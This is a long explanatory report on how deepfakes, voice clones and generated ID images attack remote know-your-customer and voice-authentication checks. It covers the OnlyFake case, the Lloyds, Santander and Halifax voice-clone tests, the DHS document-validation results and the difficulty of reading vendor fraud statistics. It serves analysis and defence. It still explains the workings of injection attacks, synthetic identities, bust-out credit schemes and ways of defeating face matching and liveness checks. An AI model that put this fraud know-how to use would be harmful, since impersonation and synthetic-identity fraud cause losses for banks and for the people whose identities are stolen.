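# Deepfakes and synthetic identities against remote identity checks

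## How identity is checked remotely, and how it was faked before generative AI

A remote identity check is how a bank, a crypto exchange or another online service works out who a customer is without meeting them. The customer typically photographs an identity document, takes a selfie and types in some personal details. Software then compares these with each other and with outside records. Some banks also recognize returning callers by voice. Generative AI can now imitate the document, the face and the voice. People who fake them mostly want to impersonate a real person or invent a fictitious one, and both crimes are older than generative AI.

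Financial firms run these checks because the law requires them to establish who their customers are. This step is called the know-your-customer (KYC) check, and its main purpose is to stop criminals from moving money through accounts that nobody can trace to them. According to the FDIC, the agency that insures US bank deposits, the American rule for banks comes from section 326 of the USA PATRIOT Act and applies to accounts opened on or after October 1, 2003. Under the FDIC's examination procedures (2024), a bank needs written, risk-based procedures that let it form a "reasonable belief" that it knows each customer's true identity.

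A reasonable belief is a fairly loose standard, and the bank can choose how to meet it, including by checking identity through the applicant's phone. An app-only bank or an exchange has no counter to send people to, but nearly every applicant carries a camera, a microphone and often a chip reader. Checking identity this way gives the firm less control. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US standards agency, describe a fully automated version of the check in which no employee takes part and the firm controls neither the place nor the device. Without a clerk to tilt the card under a lamp, the bank has only what the applicant's own hardware sends to its server, and the applicant may be the attacker.

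### One account opening, stage by stage

The applicant first photographs a driver's license. Document validation is the check that the license is authentic. NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements* says software must compare the printed text with the barcode or machine-readable lines, and must check that a physical card is in front of the camera. These requirements bind federal agencies' services, and private banks can use them as a benchmark. Some security features, such as raised lettering, are easier to check by touch than through a camera. NIST lets an automated document check accept up to one in ten fakes and reject up to one in ten genuine documents.

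A chip makes this stage much stronger. In *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks*, Rantahalvari, Silvén and colleagues (2026) explain that the chip in an electronic passport can hold a portrait and data that the issuing state has signed cryptographically, so the app can verify the signature instead of assessing a picture. Mobile driver's licenses, which are stored on a phone, carry similar signed data. In September 2026, the Treasury's anti-money-laundering bureau, FinCEN, and four banking agencies approved them for customer identification. Kimery (2026) reports in *Federal regulators say mDLs can be used for bank identity checks* that the decision also covers other government-issued digital credentials. In *Five agencies say banks may accept mobile driver's licenses*, Pape (2026) asked whether banks can read the mobile licenses.

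Checking a document doesn't establish who is holding it, so a stolen genuine license passes. Face matching is meant to catch the thief. Software converts the selfie and the license portrait to sets of numbers, computes a score for how alike they are, and declares a match if the score is above a threshold. NIST requires no more than one false match per 10,000 comparisons of different people, and no more than one missed match per 100 comparisons of the same person. These limits are strict, but they describe ordinary faces that happen to look alike and don't carry over to an image made to resemble the victim. Face matching also compares the selfie only with the card, so if a forger prints his own face on a false license, the software will correctly report a match.

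Liveness detection, which the standards call presentation attack detection, checks whether the selfie comes from a real person present at the time, either by measuring anatomical features or by looking for reactions, such as a head turn on request. It doesn't establish who that person is, so a forger who has put his own photo on the card passes this check too.

The same deepfake can defeat both face matching and liveness detection. *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (Amada, Kakizaki and colleagues, 2025) describes the two stages as functions. Face matching takes two images and returns "verified" or "not verified", while liveness detection takes a video and returns yes or no. The system accepts the applicant if both results are positive. Suppose an attacker has a document with the victim's portrait *x* and uses AI to generate a deepfake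 video, *G(x)*, from that portrait in real time. Face matching compares *G(x)* with *x*, which show the same face. Liveness detection checks for the requested movements, which *G(x)* can supply. The two stages are therefore not independent safeguards against this attacker. This is the paper's threat model, an argument about the design of the check, and it gives no success rate against any particular bank.

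In the last stage, which doesn't involve images, the firm compares the applicant's name, birth date and identity number with records. NIST accepts records from an authoritative source, meaning the issuer or somebody with direct access to the issuer's data, or from a credible source, which can be a regulated company that correlates data from several places. For Social Security numbers, the nine-digit identifiers widely used in the United States, the authoritative check is the Social Security Administration's *electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification (eCBSV) Service*. With the holder's written consent, the agency confirms or denies that a name, number and birth date match, and it flags a recorded death. This check should catch an invented name paired with a child's number, but a thief who supplies the victim's true details will pass.

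Banks have been slow to adopt the service. GAO's *Social Security Administration* (2024), a report by the US Congress's auditors, found participation below projections more than three years after the June 2020 launch. Fees had recovered about $25 million of a $62 million cost, and industry users complained that results were hard to interpret. In January 2026 the Social Security Administration gave the auditors a plan to open the service to more kinds of organization by June.

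### Proofing, authentication and the voiceprint

All four stages are part of identity proofing, which establishes who a new customer is and usually happens only once. Authentication happens later and more often, and confirms that a returning customer is the person already enrolled. It can use a password, a face or a voice.

To enroll a voiceprint, the customer speaks for a while and software reduces the recording to a stored reference, a compact description of how the voice sounds. NIST gives the example of a Gaussian mixture model, which represents a speaker's acoustic measurements as a blend of bell curves. On a later call, the system compares a new sample with the reference and produces a score. In the classic design, the score reflects how much better the customer's own model fits the new speech than a general model of speakers does. The system accepts the caller if the score is above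 a set threshold. A high score means that the sound resembles the enrolled voice, but a separate test is needed to check whether a live person produced it.

Proofing and authentication fail in different ways. In 2023, a reporter used a cloned voice to get past authentication on his own Lloyds Bank account. The pictures of identity documents from OnlyFake, a website that came to notice in 2024, were aimed at proofing. A failure in proofing can also undermine later authentication. The Federal Reserve's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Increases Synthetic Identity Fraud Threats* describes a fraudster who enrolls a fake face when opening an account and then uses it to log in. Authentication works correctly in this case, but it lets the fraudster in because the fake face matches the one enrolled.

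### Where a false sample enters

In a presentation attack, the attacker shows or plays something false to a genuine camera or microphone, such as a printed photo, a video on another screen, a mask, or a recording. In an injection attack, the attacker replaces what the camera or microphone captured with false images or sound before it reaches the software that makes the comparison. A deepfake can be used in a presentation attack, by playing it on a screen in front of the phone, or in an injection attack, by substituting it for the camera's output.

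Either attack can target any stage that uses a camera, so a photo of a license is as vulnerable as a selfie. The comparison with records doesn't use a camera, which is a good reason to keep it in the process.

Engineers designed liveness detection to catch presentation attacks, and laboratories test it against them under ISO/IEC 30107-3. A newer European specification, CEN/TS 18099, covers injection, and the European identity-proofing standard ETSI TS 119 461 calls for independent testing under it, as Rantahalvari and colleagues explain. A bank can therefore learn rather little about a product's resistance to injection from a pass under ISO/IEC 30107-3. NIST considers liveness detection helpful against injection, because injected video still has to look live, but insufficient alone. Firms must also look for signs that a genuine sensor produced the media, and analyze the media for forgery.

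### Thresholds and the four error rates

Every automated stage produces a score, and someone has to set the threshold for a pass. The false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of fakes the system accepts, and the false rejection rate (FRR) is the share of genuine items it rejects. Liveness testers call the first rate the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER), the share of attacks passed as genuine, and the second the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER), the share of genuine people flagged as attacks.

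If a high score means "genuine" and the threshold is *t*, then:

- FRR(*t*) = genuine items scoring below *t* ÷ all genuine items
- FAR(*t*) = fakes scoring *t* or more ÷ all fakes

As the threshold *t* rises, the share of genuine selfies rejected rises or stays the same, and the share of fakes accepted falls or stays the same. In an invented example with ten genuine selfies and ten fakes, four of the genuine selfies score 0.49, 0.58, 0.66 and 0.72, and the other six score above 0.75. Three of the fakes score 0.55, 0.62 and 0.71, and the other seven score below 0.49.

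| Threshold | Genuine selfies rejected | Fakes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 0.60 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.75 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The scores of fakes and real customers overlap between 0.49 and 0.71, so a fake can outscore a real customer. Moving the threshold within that range means either accepting more fakes or rejecting more real customers. To reduce both errors, the firm needs a detector that separates the two groups better.

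Developers often have plenty of genuine samples and few attacks, so they may set the threshold from the genuine samples alone. Rantahalvari and colleagues did this with detectors that read a phone's motion during a selfie, choosing a threshold at which about 1% of genuine attempts would fail. One detector rejected no genuine attempts in the test but had a FAR of 43.8% on staged attacks. An FRR or FAR quoted without the other is close to meaningless. An APCER should also be quoted with the type of attack, because a detector may stop every printed photo but miss masks. NIST's liveness requirement uses a related measure, the share of impostor attacks that the system accepts, which must be below 7%.

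Each check also rejects some honest people, and these errors add up. NIST allows systems to reject up to 10% of genuine documents and 1% of genuine faces. At those limits, about 11 in 100 honest applicants would fail at least one of the two checks (1 − 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.109, if the errors are independent), not counting any rejected by liveness detection. Firms lose customers they wanted this way, so they are probably under steady commercial pressure to make the checks lenient.

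### The invented customer

A synthetic identity is an invented person, often a mix of real and made-up data. The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud Defined* describes the fraud as using a combination of personal information "to fabricate a person or entity" for a dishonest act that brings personal or financial gain. A group of 12 fraud experts agreed on this definition in early 2021. The core elements of an identity, such as name, birth date and Social Security number, usually single out one person when combined. Addresses, phone numbers and email accounts help support the identity. Some people who use synthetic identities never intend to default, and only want to escape a bad credit record or get a job or an apartment.

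The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) explains how a synthetic identity acquires a credit record. The fraudster applies to a lender, which sends an inquiry to a credit bureau. The bureau has no history for the name, and the lender usually refuses. But the inquiry opens a credit file, which then serves as evidence that the person exists. Eventually a lender approves a small line of credit. The fraudster repays on time for months or years to raise the limits, then borrows everything available and vanishes, which the industry calls a "bust-out". A firm that consults a credit file at the records stage of a remote check may therefore confirm a fictitious person using a file that the fraudster's own applications created.

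Nobody receives an unfamiliar bill when a synthetic identity is used to borrow money. If the Social Security number is real, it typically belongs to a child, an elderly person or a homeless person who doesn't check credit reports. A child may learn of the fraud only at 18, when applying for a first car loan or student loan, and must then prove the number is theirs, because bureaus and lenders generally presume that it belongs to whoever first used it for credit. The lender loses money but may not recognize a crime. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* on synthetic identities notes that there is no real person to pursue, and that the case can look like a borrower walking away from a debt.

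Impersonation, posing as a real person whose identity has been stolen, is usually discovered sooner than synthetic identity fraud because the victim loses money directly and complains. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* lists face comparison as a defense against both crimes, but liveness detection and a notice to the customer's confirmed address only against identity theft. It lists validation with authoritative or credible sources as a defense against synthetic identities. A notice would be little use against them, since the fraudster chose the address.

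Large-scale synthetic identity fraud did not require generative AI. In 2013 the US Department of Justice charged 18 people over a ring that, according to the Federal Reserve, had built more than 7,000 synthetic identities and used them to obtain more than 25,000 credit cards. The ring kept 1,800 mailing addresses and 80 sham companies. The scheme ran for about ten years and must have involved a great deal of clerical work.

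### What generative AI makes cheaper

Generative AI mostly saves fraudsters clerical work. The Federal Reserve's *What Is Real?* describes generative tools that produce licenses, passports and utility bills, fill in applications at many institutions at once, and hold a natural-sounding conversation during account opening. Its companion toolkit adds pay stubs and bank statements to the list of documents. Portraits may have changed most. Older synthetic identities used a photo taken from social media or an image library, which couldn't show the head turning for a liveness check. These publications draw on expert interviews and public research, so they are better evidence of what the tools can do than of how often criminals succeed with them.

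A real identifier, such as a Social Security number, is harder to generate. Software can recombine stolen details into many more identities, as the Federal Reserve toolkit describes, or make up a nine-digit number, but it can't add a matching name and birth date to the government's records. AI can also save labor by making the small purchases and repayments that build an account's credit history, but it can't shorten the time needed to build a long one.

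A fraudster who wants a large loan still needs a credit history, but one who wants an account to receive stolen money and pass it on may not. In that case, the main obstacles are the document check, the selfie and whatever records the firm consults.

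## A cloned voice in 2023 and generated identity documents in 2024

In February 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox phoned the automated line of Lloyds Bank, where he had an account, and played recordings of a synthetic copy of his voice from a laptop. According to his Vice article *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice* (2023), when prompted for the reason for his call, he played a clip saying "check my balance". He then typed in his date of birth and, when prompted to say "my voice is my password", played a second clip. A few seconds later he had access to his balances and a list of recent transactions and transfers.

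Cox had made the clone with a free commercial service from about five minutes of recorded speech. Lloyds' system rejected it several times before a revised version passed. This was a presentation attack as the standards define it.

The test involved one bank and one consenting customer, who knew his own date of birth and could record as much clean speech as he liked. A thief would have to obtain a voice sample and the birth date, although Vice pointed out that data breaches have made birth dates easy to get. Cox reported only looking at the account, not moving money out of it.

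Lloyds replied that Voice ID was optional, one of several layers of security, and safer than "traditional knowledge-based authentication methods", such as security questions. The bank said it was deploying countermeasures against synthetic voices but hadn't seen anyone use one to defraud its customers. This is compatible with Cox's result. If most phone fraudsters rely on stolen answers, a voiceprint can reduce fraud overall and still be a weak defense for a customer whose voice is widely available online. Cox thought most customers were probably better off using Voice ID.

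### A second test, and the missing error rate

The BBC reporter Shari Vahl tried something similar in November 2024. An expert cloned her voice from a radio interview rather than from a sample recorded for the test. Vahl reports in *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks* that the clone passed voice identification at both Santander and Halifax. Halifax belongs to Lloyds Banking Group, and Biometric Update's *Lloyds Banking Group deploys Nuance voice biometrics* lists it among the brands that offer Voice ID. Any countermeasures the group had added in the 21 months since Cox's call didn't stop this clone.

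However, Vahl called from her registered phone number, so a criminal would have needed her unlocked phone. Santander said it had seen no fraud resulting from voice ID. Halifax's answer was almost word for word what Lloyds had told Cox.

Three successes at three banks show that the attack is possible, but they don't give a false acceptance rate. To measure one, a tester would need many customers' voiceprints, clones from several generators and a count of every attempt, including the failures. The banks' replies didn't include such a rate. Cox's failed attempts matter because a customer's risk depends on how many tries the bank allows. Suppose, for illustration, that a system accepts one clone in five and that attempts are independent. A caller would then have a 36% chance of succeeding at least once in two tries, and about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) in five. A bank that quickly switches to another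 check after a failure is therefore much better protected than one with the same error rate that allows more tries.

### What banks did about voiceprints

In July 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve conference that AI had "fully defeated" voiceprint authentication. The public tests don't support "fully", since Lloyds' system rejected some of Cox's clips, but few specialists seem to defend using a voiceprint on its own. In American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better*, the fraud adviser Jim Mortensen described banks combining a voice with a PIN or a security question, and adding software that looks for signs of synthetic speech. The same article reports a survey of 125 executives from banks, credit unions and payments firms in March and April 2025. A third said they had experienced deepfake attacks and changed their processes, 47%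 were preparing for them, and 20% had no formal plan. The survey asked about deepfakes in general, so it doesn't show how many banks dropped or kept voiceprints.

Amazon stopped accepting new customers for its call-center voice identification in May 2025 and set May 20, 2026 as the end of support, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop*. Google has also left the voice biometrics market. CX Today's *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating* attributes the departures partly to weak demand and partly to the growing risk of an embarrassing compromise. Microsoft had been retreating as well, but its notice to customers, *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2026), announced voice authentication for its call-center product from September 15, 2026.

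Some banks adopted voiceprints after the Lloyds test. In 2024, Bank of Ireland announced an upgrade costing more than €34 million that included them, according to Biometric Update's *Bank of Ireland to introduce voice biometrics to authentication for phone interactions*. Lloyds was still offering Voice ID in November 2026. On its *Voice ID* page, Lloyds Bank tells customers that a voice is unique "like a fingerprint" and that only they will be able to use theirs to access their account information. It also advises people who speak through a synthesizer not to enroll, because some synthesizers share the same voice.

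Regulators' public comments have been mild. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, told Vice in 2023 that it expected firms to follow the law whatever technology they used. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Says AI Has ‘Defeated’ Bank Voice ID Protections* reported that after Altman's speech his host, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, suggested that defenses against AI impersonation might be something to partner on. Neither comment set a rule for voiceprints.

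### OnlyFake

To open a new account, a criminal usually needs an identity document rather than a voice, and in February 2024 a site called OnlyFake was selling pictures of fake IDs for $15. Cox, by then at 404 Media, exposed it in *Inside the Underground Site Where ‘Neural Networks’ Churn Out Fake IDs* (2024). The site produced a picture of a California driver's license with a name, address and signature that 404 Media chose. The license appeared to have been photographed on a fluffy carpet, though neither the card nor the carpet existed. 404 Media then used a second fake to pass identity verification at OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange.

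As with the voice tests, this was a single success, which does not show how often the method works. But it worked against an operating exchange and required no skill at forgery. The document-generating site went offline soon after the article appeared. Its owner, who called himself John Wick, had told 404 Media that he planned to add a selfie generator, which would have targeted the next stage of the check.

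The person using the name John Wick was Yurii Nazarenko, a Ukrainian. Romania extradited him to the United States in September 2025, and on February 26, 2026 he pleaded guilty to one count of conspiring to commit fraud with identification documents. He also agreed to forfeit $1.2 million. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, in *Creator Of "OnlyFake" Charged And Pleads Guilty* (2026), his customers between about 2021 and 2024 could order licenses for all fifty states, US passports and Social Security cards, and passports for about 56 other countries. They could choose an image that looked like a scan or like a photograph of the document on a table, and could buy up to 1,000 at once.

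The maximum sentence was 15 years. In June 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan sentenced him to the year he had already spent in custody, as Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail* reported. By November he was living in Asia and giving interviews. He told Cox (2026), in *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin*, that North Koreans posing as remote IT workers had used his site.

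OnlyFake's size is uncertain. It claimed in 2024 to generate up to 20,000 documents a day, while prosecutors counted about 10,000 in total. Their figure is a minimum, and the forfeited $1.2 million suggests that the true number was higher. At $15 each, that sum corresponds to 80,000 documents, or more if many customers got the bulk discount. This estimate is rough, since prices may have varied and customers paid in cryptocurrency. Still, 80,000 documents would be only four days' output at the advertised rate, and the site ran for years, so the claim of 20,000 a day probably either described what the software could do or was plain advertising.

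### How much of it was AI

OnlyFake advertised "neural networks", and most accounts since have called its products AI-generated. Nazarenko told Cox that he began by editing passport scans by hand in Photoshop, spending up to a week on a single document. He then made templates, which were faster but still slow. Next he built a website that filled in a template with the customer's details automatically, and he added generative AI some time after that. The prosecutors' announcement doesn't mention AI.

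Ten months earlier, Vinogradov (2026) had examined publicly available samples in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* He judged that OnlyFake probably relied on templates, perhaps derived from real documents, and that generative AI may have helped with portraits, signatures and backgrounds. He offered this as a hypothesis, and Nazarenko's account supports it.

So OnlyFake is good evidence that automation made forged documents cheap, but much weaker evidence that an image model can forge one from nothing. The difference matters for forecasting, though perhaps not to a bank's fraud department, since a $15 fake that passes is a problem however it was made. A template carries over much of the real document's design, including details that image models tend to get wrong. If criminals didn't need a template, they could forge documents for which nobody had yet done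 Nazarenko's patient work.

### Whether image models can forge a document

Vinogradov tested this with a range of image models publicly available by January 2026. When he asked for a license from scratch, they produced garbled lettering and cards that looked too clean, and several put a bear on any California license. He then gave models a clean template and had them place it in a realistic scene, replace the portrait or add text. The results looked plausible at a glance, but the models had smoothed away fine security patterns and deformed small letters, often in parts of the card they weren't supposed to change.

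The maker of an identity document may engrave the portrait with a laser, print the background by another method and add inks that glitter under ordinary light. Each process leaves its own microscopic texture. The models copied the documents' overall look but not these textures. Vinogradov concluded that people may be overestimating the danger of forensically convincing AI documents. His study was qualitative. He inspected the images himself and did not calculate error rates or run the images through a deployed identity check. The study also doesn't cover image models released since.

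Das, Pavan Kumar C and Ramachandra (2026), in *From Forgeries to Foundation Models*, are more worried. Their survey of 53 publications starts from the claim that people with very little expertise can now generate high-fidelity documents. Some of their supporting evidence is shaky. For instance, they describe OnlyFake's 10,000 documents as AI-generated, which neither Nazarenko nor the prosecutors quite said. But they also tested publicly available detection models on synthetic ID cards of a kind the models hadn't been trained on. Under settings meant to favor security, even the best model had an APCER above 25%, so more than one fake in four passed as genuine.

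Both findings can be true, because Vinogradov asked whether a trained examiner could spot the fake, while Das and colleagues asked whether software would. Software can miss a fake that an expert would reject if the software doesn't check the features the expert examines.

The important question is therefore how much of that texture reaches a remote check. *IDNet* (2024), which introduces a large dataset of synthetic documents, reports that most services work from images taken in ordinary white light. Those images don't show inks that are visible only under ultraviolet light. A sharp photograph may still preserve tiny print and the dot pattern of a printed portrait, and a short video of the card being tilted can show whether a hologram changes as it should. Vinogradov accepts that blur, compression and bad lighting hide many of these cues. He also thinks that known cases of fakes passing suggest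 that some services judge little more than general appearance.

Detectors are hard to improve because real identity documents are private, which leaves researchers few to train on. *IDSPACE* (2026), which presents a generator of test documents, warns that the mismatch between available data and real documents can make evaluations unreliable. Many public datasets consist of purely digital designs, so detectors trained on them get no examples of engraved plastic.

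Software can also check whether a physical card is present, as NIST requires. The FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, calls this document liveness in its *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2026). An OnlyFake image fails this check, however good its design, if the software can distinguish a photo of a physical card from a generated image of one.

### The Homeland Security test

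The best public evidence on commercial products comes from the US Department of Homeland Security, which tested seven document validation systems in 2025 at a laboratory in Maryland. The department kept the vendors anonymous, though some later identified themselves. According to one of them, Microblink (2026), the testers used several kinds of smartphone to photograph more than 2,000 genuine documents from 23 states and Washington DC, along with thousands of fraudulent ones. To meet the department's threshold, a system had to keep each of its error rates below 10%.

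Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reported that five of the seven systems missed the threshold for FAR and four missed it for FRR. Only Microblink's system met both. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* identified another entrant as Incode, whose system rejected the fewest genuine documents but accepted nearly one fake in seven. The table applies the published rates to 10,000 applicants, assuming for illustration that 100 of them submit fakes like those in the test.

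| System | FRR | FAR | Honest applicants rejected (of 9,900) | Fakes accepted (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microblink | 3.15% | 0.88% | 312 | 1 |
| Incode | 0.6% | 13.79% | 59 | 14 |
| System 4 (anonymous) | above 97% | above 10% | more than 9,600 | more than 10 |

Incode's and Microblink's systems made different trade-offs, and a firm that mainly wanted to avoid annoying customers could reasonably prefer Incode's. System 4's results are harder to justify, because it was more than three times as likely to accept a fake card as to accept a genuine one.

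It's unclear whether any of the fakes were AI-generated. They came through a collaboration with the forensic laboratory of Homeland Security Investigations, the department's investigative arm. The only suggestion that AI was used is in a blog post by Incode, which says the test included "synthetic and tampered documents", but "synthetic" could mean AI-generated or merely fabricated. The post also isn't very reliable, since it says Incode's system caught fraudulent documents at the rate the program's goals required, which is inconsistent with a FAR of 13.79%.

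The testers photographed their material with phones, so the fakes were probably mostly physical cards. Counterfeit cards are printed and have a physical surface, unlike generated images, so the same software might do better or worse against OnlyFake's products. The results do bear on the dispute about image models, because Microblink's system separated genuine cards from laboratory fakes with few errors of either kind, using only phone pictures. Such pictures can evidently contain enough information to tell the two apart, at least in a controlled test, and most of the products weren't using it well.

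### Reading the chip

A firm can avoid judging pictures of a passport by reading its signed chip. When a state issues the passport, it computes a short digest of the data on the chip, including the portrait, and signs it with a secret key. The app reads the chip through the phone, computes the digest again and checks the signature with the state's public key. If a forger has changed one letter of the name or one pixel of the portrait, the digests no longer match. He can't produce a new signature without the state's secret key, and a better image model doesn't help him make one. The check either passes or fails, so the firm doesn't have to set a threshold for a similarity score.

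Das and colleagues note that chip reading isn't available in many remote checks and is open to relay attacks, in which the attacker passes messages between the app and a genuine chip somewhere else. An ordinary American driver's license typically has no signed chip, which is one reason the regulators' approval of mobile licenses in September 2026 matters. If a firm lets applicants without a chip send a photograph instead, a forger can claim to have no chip.

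A stolen genuine passport still passes, but its chip gives the app a trustworthy portrait to compare with the selfie.

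## FinCEN's 2024 alert and what the fraud figures measure

Nine months after 404 Media exposed OnlyFake, the US government told banks that criminals were getting past their identity checks with similar fakes. In FIN-2024-Alert004, dated November 13, 2024, FinCEN (2024) said that financial institutions had been reporting more suspected deepfakes since 2023.

FinCEN relied mainly on suspicious activity reports (SARs), which US financial institutions must file with the bureau when they suspect a crime. FinCEN also used public reporting and information from law enforcement. A SAR records only a suspicion, so the bank may be wrong that AI made the picture. SARs also miss any fakes that banks don't notice.

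Most of the schemes in the alert involve identity documents. Criminals altered genuine images of licenses or passports or generated new ones, and some used the images to build synthetic identities. Some criminals opened accounts and used them to receive and launder money from other crimes, such as check fraud, loan fraud and scams that trick people into sending a payment. Others ran funnel accounts, which collect deposits from several places for a criminal network.

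Banks often found the fakes by rechecking a customer's account-opening documents or by investigating an account that seemed suspicious for another reason. Many of the reported fakes had therefore probably passed the original check.

### Warning signs, advice and a label

FinCEN listed nine warning signs. Several concern what the customer submits: a photo that looks altered or doesn't fit the stated birth date, documents that contradict each other, a portrait found in an online gallery of generated faces, or an image or text that detection software flags. Others concern behavior during the check, such as using a third-party webcam plugin, asking to switch to another communication method after repeated technical trouble, or declining multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof such as a code sent to a phone. The remaining signs are a device or location that doesn't match the documents,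 and a new account that moves money quickly, pays gambling sites or crypto exchanges, or has many reversed payments.

The bureau cautioned that no single sign proves fraud. A traveler with a bad hotel connection could easily show two of them.

The alert recommended multifactor authentication and live checks in which the customer responds by audio or video. Multifactor authentication mainly protects accounts that already belong to honest customers, since a fraudster who opens an account can register his own phone. FinCEN acknowledged that criminals can also generate live responses, but thought those responses might expose inconsistencies in the fake identity.

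In the alert, FinCEN also asked banks to include the key term "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD" in any related SAR so that investigators could find the reports. The alert gave no count of reports or total for losses, and FinCEN doesn't appear to have published either since. Without a starting number, the "increase" is hard to interpret. Institutions filed 4.7 million SARs in fiscal year 2024 (FinCEN, 2025), so even 10,000 deepfake reports would have been about 0.2% of the total.

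FinCEN can produce such counts. In September 2026, it linked nearly $13 billion to suspected crypto investment scams run from overseas (FinCEN, 2026). According to Greig's *Treasury urges banks to file cyber scam reports* (2026), the analysis covered more than 33,000 reports from about 1,300 institutions and followed a 2023 alert. If FinCEN took as long after its 2024 deepfake alert, it would publish a count in late 2027.

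### Deepfakes that deceive people

A count of reports with the deepfake label would still mix two kinds of crime, because the alert covers deepfakes used to deceive people as well as those used to pass identity checks. A scammer may imitate a relative in trouble or an executive ordering a transfer. In one case FinCEN cites, a finance worker paid out $25 million after a video call. A stronger identity check wouldn't necessarily prevent these scams, since the person making the payment is the real account holder or an authorized employee.

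Most of the AI-related losses the FBI has counted seem to be of this kind. Its complaint center received 22,364 complaints that referred to AI in 2025, with reported losses of $893 million, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*. The FBI had not published such a figure before. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* attributes $632 million of the losses, or 71%, to investment scams. The FBI thinks its AI totals may be too low, and victims can only mention AI if they suspect it. A bank that discovers a fake customer would normally file a SAR, so many attacks on identity checks probably never enter the FBI's count.

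The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, gives a larger figure of $6.3 billion. *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), from beSpacific, describes how the group scales up the FBI's data to allow for unreported crime. Its estimates for AI and for all online crime are both about seven times the FBI's, so the $6.3 billion figure is not independent evidence about AI.

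### Entrust's 165%

Most of the figures that do concern identity checks come from companies that sell the checks. In November 2026, Entrust's *The Professionalization of Fraud* reported that deepfake detections had risen 165% in a year, to an average of one every three minutes. The data come from Entrust's own business and cover September 2025 through August 2026. Financial services accounted for 93.5% of the deepfakes.

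Entrust counted detections, which are the attacks it caught. Detections can rise because there are more attacks or because the vendor catches a larger share of them. Suppose a vendor's customers face 200 attacks in a year and the vendor catches 20% of them. The table shows two ways its detections could rise by 165% the next year.

| | Attacks | Share caught | Detections | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
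| First year | 200 | 20% | 40 | 160 |
| Next year, with a better detector | 200 | 53% | 106 | 94 |
| Next year, with more attacks | 530 | 20% | 106 | 424 |

The number of fakes that get through falls by 41% with the better detector but rises by 165% with more attacks. Entrust's headline figure is compatible with both outcomes because every vendor's series omits undetected attacks, which nobody can count.

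Much of the 165% rise in deepfake detections may reflect Entrust running more checks. Entrust gives no total for the latest year, but it reports that the volume of injection attacks rose 224% while their rate rose only 40%. If the rate means attacks per check, Entrust ran about 2.3 times as many checks as the year before (3.24 ÷ 1.40), and deepfake detections per check rose by only about 15% (2.65 ÷ 2.31). This is a rough estimate, since Entrust doesn't define the rate.

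The figures in Entrust's successive editions are also hard to reconcile. Biometric Update's *Deepfake attacks now occur every five minutes, Entrust report warns* gives the company's rate for 2024, which comes to about 105,000 a year. The later rate of one every three minutes comes to about 175,000, a rise of 67% over two years. But if detections rose 165% in the latest year alone, the year before had only about 66,000, well below the 2024 figure. The edition covering 2025, however, reported a 58% increase in deepfaked selfies, according to Biometric Update's *Protect every layer of identity to thwart deepfake injection attacks*. Entrust may have changed its definitions, its mix of customers or how it estimates totals.

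The regional figures don't fit easily either. Entrust reports increases of 462% in Europe, 2,200% in the Americas and 116% in Asia Pacific, and says that Europe has the largest share of deepfakes and Asia Pacific the second largest. If these regions made up the whole total, the overall rise would have to be at least 212%.

Some detections may also be of genuine customers. The previous edition covered more than a billion verifications, according to Entrust's *Get the Latest Insights for Global Fraud Prevention*. In a billion verifications, a detector that wrongly flagged one genuine person in 10,000 would produce about 100,000 false detections, more than half of Entrust's latest annual total. Human review could remove many of them.

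A falling rate is just as ambiguous. Entrust's document fraud rate fell from 3.1% to 2.5%, which could mean fewer forgeries or more undetected ones. In the same year, the share of detected forgeries that Entrust rated as moderately sophisticated rose from about 2% to 39%. That is a surprisingly large change in criminals' methods for one year, and a change in how Entrust grades forgeries could explain part of it.

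### What other companies count

Other companies base their figures on different data. The *H1 2026 Fraud Trends Report* (2026) from the credit bureau TransUnion covers billions of transactions at more than 40,000 websites and apps. SentiLink, which screens applications for US lenders and banks, draws on more than 500 partners. Africa Business' *AI Driving Unprecedented Fraud Scale and Sophistication* (2026) summarizes data from Smile ID, which works mainly in Africa. The *Identity Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from the identity-checking company Shufti gives a figure for crypto.

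| Company | Period | Denominator | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrust | Sept. 2025–Aug. 2026 | None for this figure | Deepfakes detected | Up 165% |
| TransUnion | 2025 | Attempted transactions | Suspected fraud, including policy violations | 3.8% |
| SentiLink | Second half of 2025 | Applications for checking and similar accounts | Suspected identity theft | Above 10% |
| Smile ID | 2025 | None for this figure | "Injection-style" attempts detected | Over 100,000 a month |
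| Shufti | First half of 2026 | Crypto verifications | Identity fraud | 22.49% |

None of these figures measures successful attacks or money lost, and only Entrust's is specifically about deepfakes. TransUnion's includes transactions that a client refused for breaking company policy. Smile ID's covers emulators (programs that imitate a phone) and other tampering, whether or not anyone used AI.

Shufti found fraud in 22.49% of crypto verifications, about four times the 5.8% Entrust reported for the same industry. The two companies have different customers and may define fraud differently, so neither figure is a good estimate for crypto as a whole.

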